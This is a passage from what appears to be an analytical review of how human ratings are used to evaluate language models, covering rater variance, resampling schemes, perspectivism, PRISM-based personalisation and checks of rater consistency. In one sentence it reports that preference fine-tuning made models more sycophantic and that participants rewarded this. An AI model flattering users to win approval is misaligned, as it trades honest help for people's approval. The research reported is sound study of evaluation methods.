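The figure of 27 is probably optimistic. It matches a calculation that treats the spread of the eight observed averages as the true spread between the models. But an F below 1 means that the averages differ by less than we would expect from the raters' disagreement alone. The standard estimate of the true variance between models is therefore negative, and researchers usually replace it with zero. If the estimate is zero, the human scores contain no evidence of a difference for more raters to confirm, though they don't show that the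 models are equally good either. Sadab and Sakhawat acknowledge that variance estimates from three raters are imprecise, and all three were university-educated and of similar age.

Treating raters as a sample doesn't always overturn a result. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs that were deliberately made to differ in quality, and people preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9% of comparisons. After allowing for the choice of raters, the 95% interval was 62.2–71.5%, well above 50%.

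### Resampling the raters

*JudgmentBench* computes its interval with a bootstrap. This method creates many datasets by drawing from the real one with replacement, so some entries appear several times and others not at all. The spread of results across these datasets estimates the error. The bootstrap needs no variance formula, but the analyst has to choose what to draw. *JudgmentBench* draws whole raters, each with all of their judgements. *LongEval* (2023), which gives guidelines for human evaluation of long summaries, instead draws raters afresh for each summary. That captures disagreement about a summary but loses any correlation between one rater's judgements of different summaries.

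The same gap existed in the Variance Estimation Toolkit (VET), software for testing whether one system really outperforms another. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) introduced its simulator in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*. The simulator generates ratings by people and responses by two systems, one drawing from the same distribution as the people and the other from a slightly altered one. The team knew these distributions, so it could calculate the true p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equally good) and check how closely an analyst could estimate it from one test set of 1,000 items with five ratings each.

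When the difference between the systems was small, the best estimate of the p-value that used only the first rating of each item was off by 0.063, while the best estimate that resampled the items and kept all five ratings was off by 0.002. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so an error of 0.063 could easily change that judgment.

This was a good reason to keep individual ratings instead of averaging them. However, the simulator generated each item's ratings separately, as if no rater had seen more than one item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used VET in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* to study how to divide a rating budget. They list this assumption as a key limitation and note that it would be valid if a large pool of raters each rated at most one item.

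Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, removed the assumption by resampling real data with known raters. They compared three schemes:

- S1 keeps raters together across all items. The analyst draws items with replacement, draws raters with replacement from the whole pool, and uses each drawn rater's scores on all the drawn items. Every rater must have rated every item.
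- S2 treats each item separately. The analyst draws items, then makes a new draw for each one from the people who rated it. A rater's scores on different items no longer stay together.
- S3 suits projects where a small group rates a whole batch. The analyst draws batches, then items within each batch, then raters from that batch's group, and uses those raters for all of the batch's drawn items.

Suppose Ben, who dislikes the new model, is one of five raters who each judged 100 prompts. Under S1, he is missing from about a third of the imitation datasets and counted two or more times in others, so the win rate changes with how often he is drawn. Under S2, the analyst draws five raters again for each prompt. Ben then supplies close to a fifth of the judgements in every imitation dataset, so his dislike hardly affects the spread of win rates. In the variance formula, S1 divides the rater variance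 by 5 and S2 divides it by 500.

### What it costs to keep raters together

Pandita and colleagues used three datasets in which people had rated text for safety or offensiveness.

| Dataset | Items | Raters | Who rated what |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES 350, safety of conversations with an AI | 350 | 123 | Everyone rated every conversation |
| Stanford toxicity data, social media comments | 107,620 | 17,280 | The same people rated each batch of 20 comments |
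| D3code, offensiveness judged in 21 countries | 4,554 | 4,309 | Raters saw only some of the items |

They repeated the following simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings:

1. Draw items and raters under one of the schemes. These ratings are the human standard.
2. Keep the items and draw raters again. The new ratings serve as the responses of model A, which is therefore an ideal imitation of the human raters.
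3. Make a third draw in the same way and change a fixed share of the ratings at random. These are the responses of model B.
4. Measure how much closer A is to the human standard than B.
5. Mix the responses of A and B at random and measure again, to see what differences arise when neither model is better.

The p-value is the proportion of differences from the mixed data that exceed those from the unmixed data. Because B is worse by construction, the p-value should approach zero as the number of ratings grows. A scheme with a higher p-value requires more ratings to detect the same difference.

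With 30% of B's ratings changed and 5,000 ratings of DICES conversations, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 under S1 and 0.019 under S2. Accuracy here is the share of items on which a model's most common label matches the human one. Six of the seven other measures Pandita and colleagues used also gave a lower p-value under S2 with the same number of ratings. The seventh, precision, never reached significance under S1 and did so under S2 only with 50,000 ratings.

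On the toxicity data, keeping each batch's raters together increased the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. This is partly because S3 draws fewer raters. With one rating per comment, 500 ratings can come from nearly 500 different people under S2, but from only about 25 draws of a rater under S3, one for each batch of 20. S3 also keeps each batch's comments together, so if comments in the same batch resemble each other, some of the increase comes from the comments and not from the raters.

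The next table gives the smallest budget at which the p-value fell below 0.05. Mean absolute error compares the full spread of labels on each item, so it uses the minority's ratings, which accuracy discards.

| Data | Share of B's ratings changed | Measure | Separate draw for each item (S2) | Raters kept together (S1 for DICES, S3 for toxicity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 30% | Accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 |
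| DICES | 30% | Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DICES | 20% | Accuracy | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| DICES | 20% | Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity | 30% | Accuracy | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity | 30% | Mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity | 20% | Accuracy | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity | 20% | Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Ignoring raters' identities on DICES seems to do modest harm when model B is clearly worse, but the harm becomes serious when the models are closer. With 20% of B's ratings changed, the difference in accuracy was not significant under S1 at any budget up to 50,000.

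The exact ratios are less reliable than the direction. Pandita and colleagues tried only nine budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true threshold for accuracy on the toxicity data therefore lies between 250 and 500 under S2 and between 1,000 and 2,500 under S3, so the increase could be from twofold to tenfold. The published p-values are the lowest across all the numbers of ratings per item tried at each budget. For D3code, the paper gives results only under S2, where accuracy needed 10,000 ratings with 30% of B's ratings changed. This result is useful for planning, but it doesn't show what happens when an analyst keeps raters together.

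Most projects have far fewer than 123 raters per item, so Pandita and colleagues repeated the experiment using only five of the DICES raters but all of the conversations. The p-values under S2 now resembled those from the toxicity data, with a clear separation between budgets. They suggest that the small number of raters may explain the resemblance. That seems plausible, since the conversations had not changed, but the experiment used one sample of five people and the paper reports the result mainly in graphs.

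A small pool also limits any bootstrap. The analyst can draw 100 ratings per item from five people only by repeating those five. Drawing five raters from a pool of five understates the rater variance by a fifth on average, which makes that part of the standard error about 11% too small. Pandita and colleagues themselves call oversampling from a limited pool a poor substitute for collecting ratings from very many people.

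Model B is also unrealistic because it is a copy of human ratings with random errors, whereas a fine-tuned model differs from its baseline in systematic ways, such as longer or more cautious answers, which some raters like and others don't. Random errors make B worse for every rater, so the simulation contains little of the rater-by-system effect that dominates the win-rate example. However, A, B and the human standard each have their own draw of raters, so differences in leniency add error that would cancel if the same people compared two outputs. The experiments show convincingly that an analyst who ignores raters' identities will be overconfident, but they don't show how many raters a developer needs to compare two versions of an assistant.

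### Which people the error bar covers

A developer can reasonably object that it never meant to make a claim about people in general. If a company's five policy specialists have the final say on what counts as a safe answer, their judgements define the standard. Shavelson and Webb explain that generalizability theory lets decision makers choose the universe to which they want to generalise, and treat a facet such as raters as fixed. When raters are fixed, their variance drops out of the formula, and the standard error in the invented example falls from 0.043 to 0.023. The 56% win rate would then be significant, but only as a claim about what those five people prefer.

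The opposite objection is that even the larger error bar is too small. The formula assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the claim is about. If a vendor's raters resemble each other more than users do, the estimated rater variance will be too low, and the raters' average may also differ from that of users. Hiring more raters from the same source won't correct either problem. Homan and colleagues note more generally that a significance test accounts for sampling error, not for an unrepresentative sample. Treating raters as a sample therefore improves on a single held-out test by measuring how much raters vary, but like that test, it still depends on who was available to hire.

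This approach also still relies on an average win rate to evaluate the new model. If the true average is 56% and the standard deviation between raters is 8 percentage points, about 23% of people would prefer the baseline more often than not. Hiring 1,000 raters would reduce the rater part of the standard error almost to zero, but it would not change that share.

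## The view that differences between raters are part of the result

Two people can rate the same outputs differently because they want different things from a model. Researchers who hold the view often called perspectivism therefore treat the share of people who prefer the baseline to the new model as a finding rather than as error around an average. They keep each rater's judgements separate and want an evaluation to show for whom the new model is better and for whom it is worse.

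### A split that the average conceals

Suppose ten raters each compare systems A and B on 100 prompts. Six of them prefer A 70% of the time, and four prefer B 70% of the time. A's pooled win rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54.$$

Ten raters who each preferred A 54% of the time would give the same overall win rate as the split group. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same people would cut the standard error from about 1.5 points to 0.5, but the win rate would still be 54%. The agreement rate barely differs either, at 49% in the split group and 50% in the uniform one. Listing each rater's win rate would show the split, at least with 100 comparisons each.

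An analyst who treats the ten raters as a sample gets a standard error of about 6.5 points and calls A's 4-point lead inconclusive. A perspectivist sees two clear results in the same data. If each rater could use the system they prefer, they would get the output they like better in 70% of comparisons, compared with 54% if everyone used A.

Pooling also involves choosing whose preferences count. If the six preferred A only 55% of the time, A's pooled win rate would be 45%, and B would win the evaluation even though most raters prefer A.

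### Why raters disagree

This view is much stronger if disagreements come from what raters want rather than from carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of outputs, each compared by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored both outputs in each pair from 1 to 5. The published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out items with high disagreement, so the researchers used the complete labels.

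The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which output was better, unless every rater had called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the classes add up to more than 100.

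| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
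| Refusals | One output complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements between raters involve matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and that most reflect individual preferences. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, so sensible people would differ over which they preferred.

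The evidence for the first part of that conclusion is better than for the second. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and their agreement on them was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6). They also analysed pairs of responses rather than individual raters, so a rater who chose the short answer about necklaces might choose a long one about cooking, or choose differently the next day. The taxonomy makes differences in taste plausible, but showing that a rater's taste is stable requires repeated judgements from the same person.

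### Confident scores for divisive outputs

A reward model that gives each output one score could still give similar scores to two outputs that divide raters. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models often don't. In a model they trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap between the scores of two outputs was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called it a tie, and 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one output and others strongly preferred the other.

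The team also tested whether a small gap could be used to find divisive pairs. They measured how often a model ranked a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair on which raters agreed, so guessing would score 0.5. Models that gave each output a single score reached only 0.40 to 0.49, even when they learned from every rater's label and not just the majority's. A model that predicted both a mean and a variance for each output did better but was still a weak detector, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It predicted which output raters preferred as accurately as the single-score models did.

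Language models used as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often in diverging pairs (73.8%) as in pairs with high agreement (73.1%). In WildBench, a benchmark with an automated judge, the researchers also examined the 50 prompts they predicted to be most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. That makes sense for measuring ability, but an evaluation of who benefits from a model has to include those prompts.

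### Why datasets should keep raters' identities

Perspectivists can only study these differences if the data record who gave each label. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail at which labels can be released: one combined label per item, the distribution of labels, each rater's labels under an anonymous identifier, and those labels with information about the rater's background. The distribution shows which items raters disagree on, but only the last two levels show whether the same people dissent each time.

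Prabhakaran and colleagues compared individual raters' labels with the majority label in three datasets. Of 82 raters who judged whether texts expressed disgust, 27 had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label, even though their own votes counted toward that label. In a dataset on sentiment, the average kappa was 0.42 for white raters and 0.37 for Black raters. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but the test seems to include about 2,390 raters when the dataset has 1,481, so the p-value is doubtful. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.26, five times the difference between the groups. Some of that spread is noise, since each person rated only 40 texts, but it suggests that results by group are a poor substitute for results by rater.

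PRISM is the best-known preference dataset built on these principles. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants first described their backgrounds and how they thought a model should behave. They then wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversial subjects, and rated up to four answers on a sliding scale. The dataset links every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile, so researchers can fit models to individual raters and check how a result depends on who took part.

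The ranking of the 21 models changed with the raters. One model fell seven places when only raters in Asia were counted, and another rose seven places when only raters in Africa were counted. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

In another analysis, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for the whole United States. When all 100 were white, the chosen model tended to have a higher average rating across the population than when the 100 were a representative sample, but non-white people were worse off, which the average alone would not show.

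### Scoring predictions for each rater

Perspectivists want evaluations to report results by rater or group, along with the full distribution of judgements. A model that claims to represent different people should also predict each person's choices. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that scored models separately on predicting the distribution of judgements and on predicting individual raters' judgements, in tasks such as detecting irony and paraphrases.

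In one example, four raters judged from −5 to 5 whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" Their scores were −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average of 1.25 is more than two points from every rater. For ratings on a scale like this, the competition measured the error on individual raters as

$$\frac{100}{a}\sum_{k=1}^{a}\frac{|t_k - p_k|}{s},$$

where $a$ is the number of raters, $t_k$ and $p_k$ are rater $k$'s actual and predicted scores, and $s$ is the range of the scale, here 10. Predicting 1 for everybody gives an error of 32.5. Predicting 5, 4, −1 and −3 gives a perfect distribution, since those are the right four scores, but an error of 65 because they belong to the wrong people. A system can therefore describe a population perfectly and still be no use to any one member of it.

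### Models fitted to individual raters

For preference learning, the equivalent test is to fit a reward model to some of a rater's choices and predict the rest. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, did this with 1,287 PRISM participants and with 40 raters who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Their method gives rater $i$ the reward function

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_k w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x, y),$$

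where all raters share the functions $\phi_k$ and only the weights $w_{i,k}$ are personal. In the experiments there were just two shared functions. Training looks for starting weights that a few labels from a new rater can quickly adjust.

On PRISM, an ordinary pooled model predicted 64.4% of unseen choices and the best personalised model predicted 65.3%. On the Reddit data, with at most 100 training comparisons per rater, the figures were 67.8% and 69.6%. Some of the gain probably came from the personalised model's newer underlying reward model. With the older one, which the pooled model appears to have used, personalisation added 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.0 on the Reddit data. None of the earlier personalised methods Cai and colleagues tried beat the pooled model on PRISM.

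The method was right only 37.9% of the time, worse than guessing, for the tenth of PRISM users whose choices it predicted least accurately. This doesn't prove that these people have unusual tastes, because if a model were 65% accurate for everybody and each person supplied ten independent test choices, the worst tenth would average about 37% by chance.

Predicting choices is also less convincing than asking people whether they like the resulting model. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later. Each of them compared four models without knowing which was which:

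- the base model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama;
- the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences;
- a version that also learned a short numerical code for each participant, which it received along with their prompts;
- a model whose instructions described the participant in words.

Participants picked a favourite from the first responses, then talked to all four models and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

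| Model | Favourite first response | Conversation rating compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Base model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in words | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Personalised fine-tuning did best, but pooled fine-tuning achieved two-thirds to three-quarters of its gain over the base model. The difference between the two was borderline significant in first choices, and significant but small in ratings, at 1.5 points. Defenders of pooling can fairly cite this as evidence that shared preferences matter more than individual differences. Both kinds of fine-tuning also made the model more sycophantic, and participants rewarded that, which shows a risk of giving people what they choose.

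Supporters of individual models can reply that the training data hid many of the differences between raters. PRISM's models had to keep answers under about 50 words, so raters had little room to disagree about length, the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The answers may also have been too alike in content for raters to reveal their different preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values they preferred in answers. But when a language model produced four answers in the usual way, only 15% of sets included at least one that favoured traditional values. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%.

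### Too few labels per person

The most serious practical objection to this view is that labels are scarce. To test personalised reward models, *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) kept only users with at least five comparisons whose prompts and choices passed filters for relevance and controversy. This left 131 of the 13,383 users in one dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models.

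One solution is to collect more data from each person, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did in a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Another is to choose better questions. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), asking users about the pairs on which the model was most uncertain worked better than asking about random pairs. Much of that evidence comes from simulated users, though, who can be poor stand-ins for real ones. In *PRISM-X*, a language model given a participant's profile and their four conversations identified their favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

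Statisticians have an older remedy, called partial pooling or shrinkage, which moves each rater's estimate towards the average when there are few data. *PEBS* (2026) applies it to how individual raters use the reward scale. For win rates, the estimate for a rater with $n$ comparisons is

$$w \times \text{own rate} + (1 - w) \times \text{average}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judgement}}/n}.$$

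In the example of systems A and B, the variance between raters is about 0.04 and the variance of a single judgement is 0.21. A rater who chooses A in 7 of 10 comparisons gets an estimated rate of 64%, and one who chooses it in 70 of 100 gets 69%. This adjustment keeps estimates from depending too heavily on a few labels, but it pulls the estimates for both groups of raters towards 54%, which is not the true rate for any rater in the example.

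### Privacy, convenient groups and a single product

Reporting results by rater requires only an anonymous number for each person, not their age or religion. But the number links everything a person wrote, and the text may identify them. PRISM obtained consent, checked for personal information and banned attempts to identify participants, but it acknowledges that some risk remains. A developer can reduce the risk further by publishing each rater's choices without their conversations, but this makes the reasons for disagreement harder to study.

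Results by group can also mislead, because an analyst who tries enough groups will find one that appears to prefer the baseline. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Sorting raters by their own results is no safer. If ten raters all preferred A 54% of the time and made ten comparisons each, about three would appear to prefer B. Analysts can guard against this by naming the groups in advance and correcting for the number of tests. If they find a group only after looking at the data, they can check whether it shows the same preference on new prompts.

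Finally, a company may have to ship one model even if its users disagree. In PRISM's US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being the favourite when it appeared with three others at random. A developer who knows which users would be dissatisfied may choose a model with a slightly lower average that few people dislike. This knowledge can also help the developer improve the product. If the four raters who prefer B just want shorter answers, a length setting might satisfy them without a second model, but a dispute about when to refuse would need a policy decision.

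## The view that each rater's consistency must be checked first

A rater who prefers the short answer about necklaces today might prefer the long one tomorrow. If so, the label doesn't record a taste that an evaluation could average with other people's or report separately. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue, in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that developers should check whether each rater holds a stable preference before deciding how to pool or separate raters. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, but they worry about tasks that ask people to judge harm, political neutrality or emotional support, which raters may never have thought about before.

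### What an agreement rate leaves out

Developers often report how much raters agree with each other, but rarely how consistently each rater agrees with themselves. An agreement rate between raters is hard to interpret without this measure of self-consistency.

Suppose a rater has a favourite in every pair of outputs but picks it only 90% of the time. By the earlier formula for agreement between two people, the rater will make the same choice $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time when shown the same pair again.

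Now suppose that two such raters agree on 73% of pairs, the rate between researchers in OpenAI's summarization project. When they share a favourite they agree 82% of the time, and when they don't they agree 18% of the time. If $c$ is their self-consistency, $A$ their agreement rate and $s$ the share of pairs on which their favourites coincide, then

$$A = sc + (1-s)(1-c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{A + c - 1}{2c - 1} = \frac{0.55}{0.64} \approx 0.86.$$

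The raters disagree on 27% of pairs but have different favourites on only 14%. In about 57% of their disagreements, they share a favourite but one of them fails to pick it, so most of the disagreement comes from instability rather than from differences in taste.

The result depends heavily on self-consistency. Each row below gives the same agreement rate of 73%.

| Rater picks the favourite | Rater repeats a choice | Favourites coincide | Disagreements despite a shared favourite |
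|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 73% | 0% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 90% | 82% | 86% | 57% |
| 85% | 74.5% | 97% | 92% |

A defender of pooling could point to the bottom row and a perspectivist to the top one. The agreement rate alone can't show which is right, because it depends on both how often raters slip and how often their preferences differ. Showing each rater some pairs twice gives an estimate of how often they slip, from which the other quantity can be calculated. The calculation assumes that raters slip independently and equally often on every pair, but real people probably slip more on close calls.

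### Answers without a preference behind them

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before it arose in training language models. Ghafouri and colleagues start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the correlation was so low that many respondents seemed to have no opinion to report. Answers given without a real opinion are called non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later researchers found that survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

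A person forms a constructed preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, people respond differently to a treatment with a 90% survival rate and one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. The answer still reflects some of what the person cares about, but a different wording might have produced a different answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues would have developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, but they accept that training on a constructed preference can be reasonable. For example, a rater who chooses output A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can learn.

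### Four checks

To look for these problems, they propose asking a rater what is in substance the same question under different conditions.

| Check | What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same item later | Only the time | A non-attitude |
| Same content reworded | The wording | A constructed preference |
| Order swapped | Which output comes first | A rater who saves effort by relying on position |
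| Related items | The item, but not the value at stake | No coherent position, or a real view that is still unsettled |

For the checks on time, wording and order, rater $a$'s score is the share of repeated items on which the two answers are close enough:

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x, c_1) - r_a(x, c_2)| \le \tau\,\big].$$

Here $X$ is the set of repeated items, $r_a(x, c)$ is the rater's answer to item $x$ under condition $c$, and $\tau$ is the largest gap that still counts as consistent. The bracket equals 1 when the gap is at most $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. For a choice between two outputs, $\tau$ is 0, and a rater who guesses scores about 0.5. For ratings out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ to 15. The check on related items uses the correlation between a rater's answers instead.

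A failed consistency check is evidence of a problem but doesn't establish its cause, because a rater with no opinion and a rater with a very unstable one can give exactly the same answers.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Few preference datasets include repeat ratings of the same item by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues used two that allow at least a rough test of consistency. One is PRISM, whose participants rated answers with a slider. The other is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful answer would be. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of 15 points or more between the ratings as inconsistent.

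| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The prompt was identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the response was identical in only 65, and a rater can consistently give different scores to different responses. The appendix also lists 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent, and the median of 56.4% seems to come from this larger set. A prompt with four responses yields six pairs of ratings, so PRISM's 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs that share a prompt. If the larger set consists mainly of these, its score differences largely reflect raters preferring one response to another.

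The clearest evidence comes from 44 pairs of ratings in which the prompt, response and model were the same. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and judged its likely cause. They called four measurement artifacts because the rater had probably misread something. In one of these, the rater gave 91 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

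| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Specific tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

All 44 repeated ratings in the table were selected for a gap of at least 15 points, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes is not a rate for repeated ratings in general, and the table doesn't show how often repeated ratings change. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. They also treat the link between content and cause as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but the link is partly built in, since one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that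 nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 25 non-attitudes concern small talk or facts. Only four cases involve values, the area that worries the authors most, and none of those is a non-attitude.

Some of the repeats may have been rated at the same time. After the opening turn of a conversation, Kirk and colleagues showed participants two responses from the same model side by side, and a model replying twice to "thank you" may well produce the same sentence both times. Several of the published examples look like replies to follow-up messages, which a person is unlikely to have typed word for word in two conversations. A score of exactly 50 also appears in four of the nine published PRISM examples. The slider didn't show its number, so participants were unlikely to hit the middle that often by aiming for it, and some may have left one slider untouched.

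For preference learning, it matters when a rater's inconsistency occurs. If a rater was stricter on one day than on another, the change affects both outputs in a comparison and cancels, just as leniency does. If the rater gave different scores to two identical answers on the same screen, the difference doesn't cancel, and a reward model may learn from a difference that doesn't exist. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds noise within each person's ratings because it is more demanding than a simple choice.

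### Seven pairs of prompts

PluriHarms contains no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings and found seven. One researcher judged the two prompts equally harmful in three pairs and judged one prompt worse in the other four, for example because it asked for more graphic detail.

This exposes a problem with the count of 240 inconsistent pairs, which includes every gap of 15 points or more. In 106 of those pairs, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researcher also considered worse. These are correct answers by the study's own standard, and removing them leaves 134 of 673, or about 20%.

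The three equivalent pairs are more informative.

| Pair | Average scores | Gap of more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| All three | – | 16.7% |

Raters were mostly consistent, with 70.8% of the scores on equivalent prompts within 15 points of each other, but one person gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such gaps to surface wording. That is plausible for the app prompts, where the averages are almost identical and some raters scored the first version higher while others scored the second higher. The reactor prompts are less clearly equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while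 suppressing automatic shutdowns. The average score fell by 15 points between them, so either the wording influenced many raters in the same way or the prompts don't mean quite the same thing.

Seven pairs are too few to show how often rewording changes judgements in general, and the 16.7% depends on which three pairs qualified. With only the app and reactor prompts, it would be 23%. A follow-up survey adds little evidence because it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts. Its figure of 13% inconsistent raters corresponds to two people.

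### Do inconsistent raters change the harm labels?

The most striking claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. It rests on a different measure, which doesn't use repeated or reworded items:

1. Three language models sorted the 150 prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
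2. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of the rater's scores.
3. They divided it by the variance to expect if they had drawn the same number of prompts at random from everything the rater scored.

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful on the same subject. A rater who gives a low score to a question about gun laws and a high score to a request for help with arms trafficking is making a sensible distinction that raises the ratio.

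The measure also favours strict raters. In an invented example, two people give five harmless prompts a score of 0. For five prompts about self-harm, the strict rater gives 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and the permissive rater gives 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. Neither contradicts the other's ordering. Yet the strict rater's ratio is 0.008 and the permissive rater's is 0.45, because the strict rater has almost no room to vary scores near the top of the scale. Dividing by each person's own variance doesn't solve this, since the harmless prompts keep that variance high for both.

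This could explain much of the main finding. Raters with below-median ratios scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are biased towards permissiveness. But the same pattern would appear if all raters were perfectly consistent and some were stricter than others.

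The effect is also smaller than the headline figures suggest. The 13.2 points are the difference between two halves of the group, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the majority labels, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most scores exceeded 50. Of the 150 labels, 17 changed when panels were drawn from only the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and 11 changed when they were drawn from only the less consistent half. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding these together, as 28 of 150 is 18.7%, but removing only the less consistent half changed about 11% of labels.

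Some of those labels would change even if the raters were removed at random. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, with 64% of them in the middle three of eleven intended harm levels. The label of a prompt near 50 can change whenever the panel does. A control would be to remove a random half of the raters and count the labels that change.

### Moral choices repeated over two weeks

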